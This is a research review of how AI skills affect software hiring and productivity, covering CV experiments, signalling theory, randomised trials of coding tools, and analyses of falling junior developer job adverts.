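NACE's *Ready or Reluctant* describes growing resistance to AI among young people, even as employers ask for it. Only a third of students graduating in 2025 had used AI in their job search, mostly for cover letters, CVs and interview practice, according to NACE data reported in Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026). In NACE's spring survey, 43% of employers said they had detected applications written by AI, so a student could reasonably conclude that using AI is both expected and risky.

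Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering was about 7.1%, and that graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have jobs. It attributes this partly to the huge number of students who chose computing during the boom. Universities have responded with more training in AI tools and with internships designed around particular businesses. They say that most graduates eventually find work, though increasingly at smaller firms that want help working out what to do with AI, rather than at the technology giants.

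Jack Zemke, who studied computer science at Tulane University in New Orleans, sent out hundreds of job applications and heard almost nothing. Days before graduating, he was showing a group project, an AI-powered search tool, at an engineering conference when an employee of a civil engineering firm told him the firm needed "an evangelist" for AI. He took the job, stayed for a year and moved to an AI startup in the summer of 2026. A survey of technology employers would not have covered the firm that gave him his first job.

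## Experiments on whether AI skill wins jobs and predicts good work

Jack Zemke could show an employer a working search tool, but most applicants can only claim on a CV that they are good with AI, which anyone can do. Economists have a theory of when employers should believe such claims, and several experiments now test whether they do.

### When a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones

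A signal is something an employer can observe, such as a degree or a test result, that is evidence of ability it cannot observe. Michael Spence (1973), who developed the theory, argued that a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if weak candidates need more time, money or effort to get it. The difference must also be large enough that getting the signal is worthwhile for strong candidates but not for weak ones.

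Suppose employers pay $8,000 extra to engineers with a certain certificate, and earning it takes effort worth $5,000 to a strong engineer and $12,000 to a weak one. Only strong engineers get the certificate, so employers can tell the two apart. Then AI help with the coursework reduces the effort to $1,000 and $3,000. A weak engineer still needs three times as much effort, but now everyone gets the certificate. Employers learn nothing from it and have no reason to keep paying the extra $8,000.

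Claiming AI skill on a CV takes almost no effort, and only the risk that an interviewer will check discourages lying. A short online certificate is slightly better evidence of skill, though a weak engineer can probably finish the course almost as fast as a strong one. Portfolios of finished projects used to be good evidence, because a weak programmer might need months to build what a strong one could build in a few weekends. Coding agents have shrunk that gap, so a portfolio, like a take-home test, is now more convincing if its author has to explain it.

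### Identical CVs with and without AI skills

Recruiters favour candidates who claim AI skills, at least in experiments. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They report 921 in Britain and 729 in the United States, and their abstract also mentions Germany. In August and September 2025, each recruiter looked at 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose which candidate in each pair to invite to an interview. Together they made 22,195 choices. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Some CVs didn't mention AI, some claimed AI skills, and some added a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a university or a technology company. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work.

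Across the three jobs, AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points, and software engineers gained the most. If recruiters didn't care about AI skills, they would choose each of two otherwise equal candidates half the time. Recruiters chose a software engineer who only claimed AI skills about 60% of the time, and one with a LinkedIn certificate about 71% of the time. But most of the differences between a certificate and a claim alone were small enough to be due to chance.

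AI skills also helped older engineers. Software engineers aged about 60 without AI skills won about 38% of the time against rivals aged about 32. A company or university certificate raised this to 44–50% in one part of the paper and 50–55% in another.

In Spence's theory, a claim that takes no money or effort to make shouldn't persuade anyone. Such a claim may have worked here because the recruiters risked nothing by believing it. They weren't spending their own money or their employer's, and they wouldn't have to interview or work with a bluffer. Making people choose one of two CVs also magnifies small preferences. A recruiter with two nearly identical candidates may pick the one with an extra line about AI while thinking that it hardly matters, but when filling a real vacancy, the recruiter can reject both.

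The effect could be much smaller in practice. Winning 60% of the time against an equal rival means odds of 1.5 to 1. If a typical applicant has a 7% chance of an interview, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises it to about 10%, by this rough conversion. That is a gain of about 3 points rather than 10, though three more interviews per hundred applications would still be useful to an engineer.

The results also can't show which skills recruiters wanted, because the software CVs mixed AI fluency, such as AI-assisted debugging and writing prompts for code, with AI-building skills such as PyTorch. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose the AI-skilled software candidate about 75% of the time, while those who seldom used it distinguished much less between the candidates.

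A field experiment with real employers found that AI skills on a CV made no significant difference overall to interview rates. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to entry-level vacancies in Britain in 2021, with AI skills on about half of the CVs, chosen at random. With about 590 CVs in each group and interview rates near 7%, the experiment could reliably detect only rises of about four percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a rise of three. It also took place before ChatGPT, when AI skills meant things like machine learning, and it left out software development.

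A team led from the University of Hong Kong has registered a newer experiment of this kind, *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*. The team planned to send fictitious job applications between February and August 2026 and track which ones employers answered. The results would show how much employers value AI skills when they are filling real jobs and have money at stake.

### Admitting that AI helped

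Applicants and new employees may worry that admitting to AI use will count against them. In an earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The whole penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, repeated the test at Microsoft in autumn 2025 with 447 engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled each piece's author as a beginner or a very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on whether the reviewer would recommend the author for a job. The results rule out a penalty as large as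 the one in the Chinese study.

Some reviewers may have missed the label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in 12% of the reviews with the AI label and 3% of those without it, so at least some noticed the label.

Reviewers rated identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when they believed a beginner had written it, and they rated the author as less competent. They were no less willing to recommend the beginner for a job, so the bias may do more harm after hiring than before. The two seniority labels were far apart on Microsoft's career ladder, and a difference of one level would probably matter less.

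The effect of gender is less clear. Pringle (2026), in *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*, reports on a study in which people judged the same AI-made CV more harshly under a woman's name. In Stephany and colleagues' experiment, recruiters chose women more often than men, with or without AI skills. The first study tested reactions to using AI to write an application, while the second tested the effect of claiming AI skills in one.

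Being watched may also change how people use AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers got recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. When other people could see how much the workers relied on the AI, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have been more accurate than the AI no longer were. The work wasn't programming, but the interviewer in an AI-assisted interview watches every prompt, so a nervous candidate might use AI less well there than at work.

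### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A cover letter written for a particular job used to be a fairly good sign of a serious and capable applicant, because only such an applicant would make the effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened when AI removed that effort, using data from coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Clients there post small projects, such as building a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on the proposal.

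Before language models were common, clients on a freelancing site would pay more to hire someone who wrote a tailored proposal. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. A high score reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job successfully. After language models became common, clients' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and a high score no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less effort tended to score higher.

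To find out who would lose, Galdin and Silbert built a model based on Spence's theory. Each freelancer knows their own ability and their cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able freelancers find that effort easier. Clients can't see ability, so they infer it from the proposal and the profile and choose the bid that looks like the best value. Galdin and Silbert estimated each freelancer's ability and costs from the prices and effort the freelancers had chosen and how often such bids won.

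Before language models, clients relied heavily on written proposals to judge a freelancer's ability. The estimated correlation between a proposal's score and its author's ability was 0.55, while everything else clients could see, including the freelancer's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Clients would have paid an estimated $52 more for a freelancer one standard deviation more able.

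Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with proposals that revealed nothing. Clients hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle when competing almost entirely on price. Clients were about as well off as before because they paid less for weaker freelancers.

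Those hiring shifts come from a simulation in which the signal collapses completely. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened on Freelancer.com after the site gave its higher-paying members a one-click proposal writer in April 2023. They examined 5.8 million bids for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a language for building websites. The correlation between a tailored proposal and a reply from the client fell by 52%, and it fell further among experienced clients. They found no change in total hiring or wages, so the predicted fall in pay had not appeared in the first five months. These results don't show whether the mix of people hired changed.

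Clients began to rely more on freelancers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site and are harder to fake. The correlation between a freelancer's score and getting a reply rose by 22%. This is bad for beginners, who could once make up for a thin record by writing an unusually careful proposal. AI has made that much less effective.

Ordinary employers don't seem to favor applicants with AI-polished letters either. In *Labor market signals* (2026), economists at Tilburg University gave some job seekers AI help with their cover letters. Recruiters from companies including Philips and Rabobank judged the letters, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026). The letters improved, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants didn't get more interviews, because AI had mostly polished the standard passages that recruiters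 care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants might be using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

AI can make applications more or less informative. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, giving people ChatGPT made employers and start-up investors 4–9% less accurate at picking good candidates, but made selection more accurate in some settings. By Spence's logic, the effect depends on whom AI helps more. If experts can do far more with AI than non-experts can, applications written with it will show who the experts are.

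### Randomised trials of coding tools

Even an honest claim of AI skill is useful to an employer only if people who use AI well do better work. Most of the trials test the simpler question of whether engineers work faster with AI than without it.

Early trials of AI coding tools found large productivity gains. In one experiment, 95 developers each wrote a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished about 56% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises a larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which those randomly given Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Junior developers gained most. Senior developers who knew their codebase well showed little or no speed-up, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

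METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought it had saved them time.

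That trial is now dated because its developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are several generations old. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and included newer agents. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

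| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI on time or output |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, one set task | 95 | 56% faster |
| Copilot at three companies | 4,867 | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16, experienced | 19% more time (range 2% to 39% more) |
| METR from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR from August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more) |

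METR (2026) considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Holding back tasks can greatly lower the measured average. For example, if AI saves a developer 10% of the time on six tasks and 80% on four others of the same length, the true average saving is 38%, but the trial measures 10% if the developer holds back those four. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Developers running several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

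METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on which of three ways the question was asked, and made them 3 times as fast (METR, 2026). The speed figure may be higher partly because people now do small jobs that weren't worth doing before. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial involved different people, but the comparison is a good reason to discount the survey answers. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains.

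METR (2026) used records of seven employees' Claude Code sessions to estimate that they did the tasks they gave it about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats this as an upper limit because people give an agent the tasks it is good at.

Speed is also an incomplete measure of an engineer, because someone who finishes more tasks but leaves colleagues to find the mistakes would look excellent in most of these trials. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so companies' output rose by less than their coding productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. The developers' individual gains persisted, but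 review times and bugs grew several times faster.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that the randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it, whereas an employer choosing between two applicants who will both have AI needs to know which will use it better. A better test would give everyone the same tool and measure how much the results vary. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, gives a hint of this variation. AI saved 6% of the time overall but 25% for the developer it helped most, though the highest figure among dozens may be partly due to luck. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, so they had some idea of when AI was worth using, which is part of AI fluency.

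### What people learn when AI does the work

An engineer can be productive with AI and learn little from it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses within 50 minutes. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that the student had to write or adapt the code. The students then answered twelve questions about their own code from memory, apart from the extracts they were shown, including which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed.

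Students with the agent built better games in less time, but they understood their code less well. The gap in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. In the last part of the experiment, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their games, such as a reset button, with help only from the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better because it started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse.

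The students who understood least had mostly pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's edits without reading them. Most still preferred the agent. The exercise was short and used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and the students had no reason to care about the code afterwards. An engineer who will be on call when the program fails has a much stronger reason to read the code.

In the experiment, chatbot users who had scored higher on a programming quiz beforehand built better games. Everyone who used the agent built a good game, and their quiz scores didn't predict its quality. In both groups, quiz scores predicted how well students understood their code. If this holds for job applicants, it supports interviewers' practice of asking about the code as well as grading the finished program.

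Balepur and colleagues also cite Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, as evidence that AI tools designed to complete tasks make it harder for people to learn new skills. How people use AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI available. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, while the number of times they asked for help did not explain who improved. More motivated people may have both reasoned more and improved more, but the result is another reason for managers not to judge juniors by their token counts.

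### Whether directing AI is a separate skill

Employers need to test AI skill separately only if it differs from engineering skill. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, looked for a difference by having 100 students build small applications without seeing the code. The students wrote instructions to an AI, tried out the result and asked for changes. Each student also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

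Knowledge of computer science predicted success better than writing skill did, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.29, and it still predicted success after the researchers controlled for general reasoning. It helped even people who couldn't read the code, perhaps because it taught them what to ask for and what was likely to go wrong. But computer science scores account for only about 15% of the variation in students' success. Some of the rest is measurement error, and some may be a separate skill at directing AI.

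*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found more direct evidence of a separate skill, though on general problems rather than programming. People scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than alone, and the weakest gained most. Their ability to solve problems alone was only moderately correlated with their ability to work with AI, so the ranking changed when AI was available, although the best people alone were likely to stay on top. Those who were good at working out what others know and think got better answers from the AI but were no better at solving problems alone. This may be because a good instruction supplies what the AI doesn't know.

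Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed professional engineers over time and found that they were spending less of their effort creating code and more on directing, evaluating and correcting AI. Vella and Blincoe call this "supervisory engineering work".

None of these experiments followed anyone into a job. Thorgeirsson and colleagues graded small applications made in a laboratory and did not test whether the higher scorers became better engineers. *Better Together* (2025) came a little closer to real hiring, with trials in which an AI interviewed applicants for junior technical jobs. The study used records of 4,372 candidates to test how well the AI's report predicted the result of a later interview with a human. It did not measure long-run job performance, so the two interviews could agree about a candidate and both be wrong.

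Employers can improve their tests without waiting for that evidence. Romaniuk draws on personnel research that recommends scoring each ability separately, agreeing on standards in advance and combining the scores of several independent assessors. Few researchers have examined whether software firms do this.

Research also lags behind the tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) noted that the productivity studies it reviewed all examined autocomplete or chat tools, not agents. An employer that began checking its test against job results in 2025 may know who was good at using a chatbot, while its engineers now spend much of the day supervising agents.

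## What software job adverts ask for

Job adverts show what employers ask for when they have a real post to fill, whereas experiments show how recruiters choose between invented candidates. Researchers also have millions of adverts to count. In the US, employers advertising for software developers ask for more years of experience than they did in 2022, and fewer of their adverts are open to beginners. Adverts are weaker evidence of how many people employers hire, and weaker still of whether employers want AI fluency.

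### What an advert is evidence of

Much of the American research uses data from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. The company gathers adverts from more than 50,000 online sources and records each advert's job title, employer and location, and the experience, education and skills requested. The job site Indeed publishes counts of the adverts it lists.

One advert can represent many jobs or none. Suppose a bank hires 30 graduates a year through a single advert and ten experienced engineers through ten separate ones. Counting adverts would suggest that it hires ten seniors for every junior, when it actually hires three juniors for every senior. If the bank ended its graduate programme, the count would fall by only one advert in eleven, although 30 graduate jobs a year would disappear. Jobs that go to former interns or friends of the staff may never appear online.

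Recruitment agencies also make it harder to tell how many jobs the adverts represent. In October 2022, 38% of the developer adverts that Westby and colleagues studied came from the sector that includes temporary staffing agencies. Two agencies may advertise the same client's vacancy, or one may post an advert mainly to collect CVs.

*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) finds that openings for engineers have risen 44% since January 2024 while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to recruit. AI may also explain part of the gap, because it makes it easier to advertise posts that employers may never fill. But the openings come from over 9,000 technology companies around the world, and the hires are American, so some of the gap may just be growth abroad.

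The way a site counts adverts also affects its figures. Indeed averages its daily counts of live adverts. This avoids counting a relisted advert twice, but an advert that stays up for 60 days has twice the weight of one that comes down after 30. If senior posts take longer to fill, Indeed's figures will exaggerate how many there are.

### Junior adverts fell further than senior ones

Westby and colleagues carried out the fullest study of junior and senior developer adverts. They collected 5.7 million American adverts dated January 2019 to March 2025, and called an advert junior if it asked for three years' experience or less and senior if it asked for four or more. Their main comparison covers only the 12 months on either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it ends before coding agents were in wide use.

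They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how the gap between two groups changes after an event. They grouped the adverts by job title, region, month and experience level, and estimated this equation:

ln V_cjm = α + δ·Junior_cjm + θ·(Post_m × Junior_cjm) + μ_m + γ_c + X_cjm + ε_cjm

V is the number of adverts for job title j in region c and month m. Junior is 1 for junior adverts and 0 for senior ones, so δ is the usual gap between the two. Post is 1 from November 2022 onwards. μ_m accounts for anything that affected all adverts in a particular month, such as a rise in interest rates, and γ_c accounts for lasting differences between regions. X is a set of controls for population, firm size and industry, α is a constant and ε is the error. The coefficient of interest, θ, measures how much the gap between junior and senior adverts changed after ChatGPT came out.

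In the simplest version, θ is −0.151. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means junior adverts fell by 1 − e^(−0.151), or 14%, relative to senior ones. The other four versions, with different controls, give 14% or 15%. The margin of error runs from about 9% to 18%. With the estimate of δ, the result implies that a typical group had about 47 junior adverts for every 100 senior ones before November 2022 and about 40 afterwards.

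This measures the effect of ChatGPT only if the gap would have stayed the same without it. Westby and colleagues found no trend in the gap in the months before the release. The gap opened almost immediately afterwards and stayed open for the whole year, though a shift that fast may be hard to attribute to a tool most firms had barely tried.

The 14% is a relative fall, and most of what a beginner would have noticed was the general slump. The study's appendix gives the number of adverts in its sample and the shares that were junior and senior, which allows a rough count:

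| | October 2022 | October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer adverts in the sample | 45,473 | 18,923 | −58% |
| Senior (four or more years) | about 22,600 | about 9,600 | −57% |
| Junior (three years or less) | about 9,200 | about 2,700 | −70% |

If junior adverts had fallen only as fast as senior ones, about 3,900 would have remained in October 2023. The faster fall accounts for about 1,200 of the 6,400 junior adverts lost, or just under a fifth. The sample probably overstates the slump because it leaves out any combination of title and region with fewer than five adverts in a month, so the few adverts left in those markets aren't counted.

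These counts also imply a bigger relative fall than the regression does, from 41 junior adverts per 100 senior ones to 28, or 30%. The regression gives small and large groups of adverts equal weight and averages over the whole year, whereas October 2023 was near the end of that year. Both methods show a fall, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

### Other occupations and large firms

To test whether beginners did badly in every technical job in 2023, Westby and colleagues compared junior developer adverts with junior adverts in all other computer and mathematical occupations. The developer adverts fell by 11% to 13% relative to the others, though the margin of error is wide.

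On the usual reading, the same regression shows that junior adverts in the other computing jobs also fell, by about 14% relative to senior ones. Adding the two falls gives about 25% for developers, far more than the 14% in the main estimate, which suggests that the figure depends heavily on which adverts are in the sample. It also suggests that something was reducing openings for beginners across computing, and reducing them more for developers.

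The cause could still be AI. For one check, the researchers compared developers with an artificial group built from the occupations that had most resembled software development before ChatGPT. These included data scientists and web designers, whose work AI can also partly do. If AI reduced junior hiring in those jobs too, the comparison understates its effect on developers.

Mechanical engineers are a better comparison because they need similar degrees and earn similar salaries but do more hands-on work. Adverts for junior mechanical engineers showed no clear break in trend around November 2022. However, the monthly estimates vary too much to rule out a modest fall, and mechanical engineering had no pandemic hiring boom as large as software's. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against an economy-wide cause than against a slowdown in the technology industry after its hiring boom.

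The relative fall in junior adverts was about 20% at firms that posted many adverts and about 13% at the rest. The top fifth of firms by number of adverts posted 80% of the total, so beginners could not avoid the fall just by applying to firms that posted fewer. The fall was also bigger in the largest metropolitan regions (23%) than in the others (18%).

The fall was about 20% in industries that post many developer adverts, such as finance and information, and 4% in those that post a moderate number, such as construction and health care. It was 23% in industries that post the fewest, including hotels and restaurants, but that figure is the least certain because it comes from only 198 groups of adverts, compared with more than 32,000 for the industries that post many.

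### More experience for the same job title

The adverts that remained also asked for more experience. The average requirement for software jobs rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later, an increase of only about four months. A small rise in the average can come from large changes in a minority of adverts. If one advert in nine had switched from asking for two years to asking for five, and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have risen by about as much.

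The average experience requirement can rise because employers ask for more experience in the same jobs, or because they advertise more of the jobs that already required more. Suppose 80% of adverts are for a "Software Engineer" with four years' experience and 20% are for a "Principal Software Engineer" with ten, which makes the average 5.2 years. The average rises to about 5.5 if the software engineer adverts start asking for 4.4 years. It also rises to 5.5 if no requirements change but principal engineers become 25% of the adverts.

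Westby and colleagues separated the two with what economists call a shift-share decomposition. The average is

E = Σ s_i × e_i

where s_i is job title i's share of the adverts and e_i is the average experience its adverts ask for. They first kept the shares at their 2022 values and let the requirements change, which raised the average by about 0.35 years. Then they kept the requirements fixed and let the shares change, which raised it by about 0.01. Nearly all of the increase therefore happened within job titles. The title "Software Engineer" contributed a lot, because firms use it for people at almost any level.

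The researchers describe this as employers raising the bar for the same job. But the average experience required would also rise if a firm that used to post one "Software Engineer" job for beginners and another for people with five years' experience stopped posting the first. Employers who advertised the same title in the same region both before and after ChatGPT cut the junior share of those adverts from 21.7% in October 2022 to 14.7% a year later. So the change was not only due to a different mix of employers hiring, but these employers could have raised their requirements for the same jobs or posted fewer junior ones.

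About a third of developer adverts don't state how much experience they need, and that share rose from 30.2% to 34.6% in the year to October 2023. Part of the measured fall in junior adverts could therefore come from employers no longer writing "two years" in them. A statistical model trained to guess the level of the adverts without a number from their skills, title, pay and employer was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding its guesses to the count left the timing and size of the fall about the same.

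Alicia Modestino, who co-wrote the study, had found in earlier work with Shoag and Ballance that firms raise their requirements when workers are plentiful and can lower them again when workers are scarce. Developers were scarce in early 2022 and plentiful in 2023.

### Rewriting jobs across the economy

Employers may change what a job consists of as well as how much experience it needs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for such changes in American job adverts of all kinds from January 2021 to June 2025. They sampled 9.4 million of Lightcast's 188 million adverts. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and classify each task by whether current AI tools could greatly reduce the time it takes without lowering its quality. An advert full of such tasks gets a high AI exposure score.

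Most studies give each occupation one fixed score for AI exposure. Wang and colleagues score each advert, so an occupation's score can change as employers rewrite its adverts. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and has since partly recovered.

Their breakdown of the fall in exposure resembles the one for experience. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about 52% of the fall came from employers advertising fewer of the jobs that AI could help with most, 39% from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs, and 9% from the two happening together. For senior jobs, 71% of the fall came from changes in which jobs employers advertised. For junior jobs, changes in the listed tasks mattered more, so a beginner may find fewer adverts of some kinds and different work in those that remain.

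This is compatible with the software result, in which the mix of titles barely mattered, because the two studies compared different groups. Westby and colleagues looked at years of experience within one occupation, so they could not see employers shifting their hiring from developers to nurses, as Wang and colleagues could.

Senior adverts had higher exposure to AI than junior ones, the reverse of what the argument about routine coding suggests. This is probably because most junior adverts in the whole economy are for jobs that AI hardly affects, such as care, food service and shop work. The result doesn't show that a senior developer's work is easier to automate than a junior's.

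The exposure scores also depend on the wording of adverts, which AI may increasingly write. If managers began using chatbots to write job descriptions in 2023, the listed tasks could have changed while the work stayed the same.

### Soft skills and AI-building skills

To see what kinds of skill employers wanted from juniors, Westby and colleagues took the 100 most common skills in developer adverts and calculated what share of the adverts asking for each one were for junior roles. They then projected these shares to November 2023 from the trend in the year before ChatGPT's release, and compared the projections with the actual shares.

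| Skill | Predicted junior share, November 2023 | Actual junior share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 0% | 20.9% | +20.9 |
| Problem solving | 13.1% | 16.7% | +3.6 |
| Attention to detail | 23.2% | 25.2% | +2.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27.8% | 14.3% | −13.5 |
| Machine learning | 33.5% | 16.8% | −16.7 |

They conclude that the remaining junior jobs moved towards problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and away from AI. That makes sense if employers want people who can do what AI can't, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for the fall in junior adverts. Communication shows the largest gain, at 20.9 points, because the share of junior adverts asking for it was falling before ChatGPT, and extending that trend in a straight line takes it to zero by November 2023. That forecast is implausible, so most of the gain comes from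 a bad forecast rather than a change in what employers wanted. The gains for problem solving and attention to detail are small and rest on a single month.

This report uses the definition of the skills figures in the study's appendix, which fits the rest of the numbers. The caption above the figures instead describes them as the proportion of junior adverts that asked for each skill. That can't be right, because only about one developer advert in ten asked for any AI skill in October 2022, so a third of junior adverts could hardly have been on course to ask for machine learning.

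The study's measure of AI skills covers building AI rather than AI fluency. It uses Lightcast's list of 110 skills, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and neural networks. The list also has some unexpected entries, such as "sorting algorithm" and "interactive kiosk", but it doesn't include prompt writing, GitHub Copilot or any other AI coding assistant.

The share of developer adverts asking for at least one skill on the list rose only from 10.5% in October 2022 to 13.1% two years later. The study's text reports that junior adverts with these skills fell by 86.1%, but its counts fell from 1,915 to 1,029, which is 46%. The calculation seems to have divided the loss of 886 adverts by the later count instead of the earlier one. The same error affects the senior figure, where a fall from 4,338 to 3,934 is 9.3%, not 10.3%.

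The correction weakens one of the study's more striking claims, but not the conclusion drawn from it. In October 2022 there were 44 junior adverts asking for AI-building skills for every 100 senior ones, and two years later there were 26. The ratios for developer adverts in general were similar, at 41 in October 2022 and 28 a year later. Learning AI-building skills such as PyTorch doesn't appear to have protected beginners from the shift towards experience, or to have made things much worse for them.

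### How far the shift had gone by 2026

The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a charity that teaches girls to program, published newer figures on 8 December 2026 in *Computer Science Still Matters*. Girls Who Code says the study draws on tens of millions of adverts, the career histories of women with computer science degrees, and focus groups. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the main results in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*.

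Between early 2022 and early 2026, the share of American developer adverts asking for two years' experience or less fell from 19.3% to 14.1%, while the share asking for ten years or more rose from 10.7% to 15.9%.

The first change amounts to a 27% fall in beginners' share of the adverts. The study also reports that the number of entry-level developer adverts has fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the summary that accompanies Lichtenberg's article gives the 27% as a fall in the number of adverts. A share can fall while the number rises, if other adverts increase faster. The number can also fall by much more than the share. If an industry's 1,000 adverts, 193 of them for beginners, shrank to 750, of which 14.1% were for beginners, about 106 beginner adverts would be left, a fall of 45%. The study measures the change in share from early 2022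 and the change in number from late November 2022, so the two figures can't be combined to calculate the change in the total number of adverts.

By early 2023, adverts for people with ten or more years' experience had overtaken those for beginners. If neither share went past its current level along the way, both were between 14.1% and 15.9% when they crossed. The beginners' share had therefore fallen by at least 3.4 of the 5.2 points it has lost in total within about a year, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. The starting point was also unusual, because developer adverts on Indeed peaked in early 2022, as Associated Press notes, and employers who could not find experienced people then had the most reason to settle for beginners.

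Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute told Lichtenberg that the decline was "definitely statistically significant". With so many adverts, almost any change would be significant, and significance shows that a change is real but not what caused it.

The market looks much more senior still in Indeed's figures. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3% of the developer adverts on its site were for senior roles and 4.5% were entry-level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the company's research arm. No other sector it examined had as high a senior share. The sources differ mainly because they define "junior" differently.

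| Source and date | Junior or entry-level means | Share of developer adverts | Senior means | Share of developer adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westby and colleagues, October 2023 | three years or less | 14.5% | four years or more | 50.9% |
| Burning Glass Institute, early 2026 | two years or less | 14.1% | ten years or more | 15.9% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, early 2026 | simpler duties, usually 0–1 years | 4.5% | strategic or specialised duties, usually 5 or more years | 69.3% |

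Indeed now uses a program to assign each advert a seniority level, instead of relying on job titles or stated years of experience. The program bases the level on the job's duties, such as whether the person will manage others, and on the training it needs. People checked a random sample and agreed with the program about 95% of the time.

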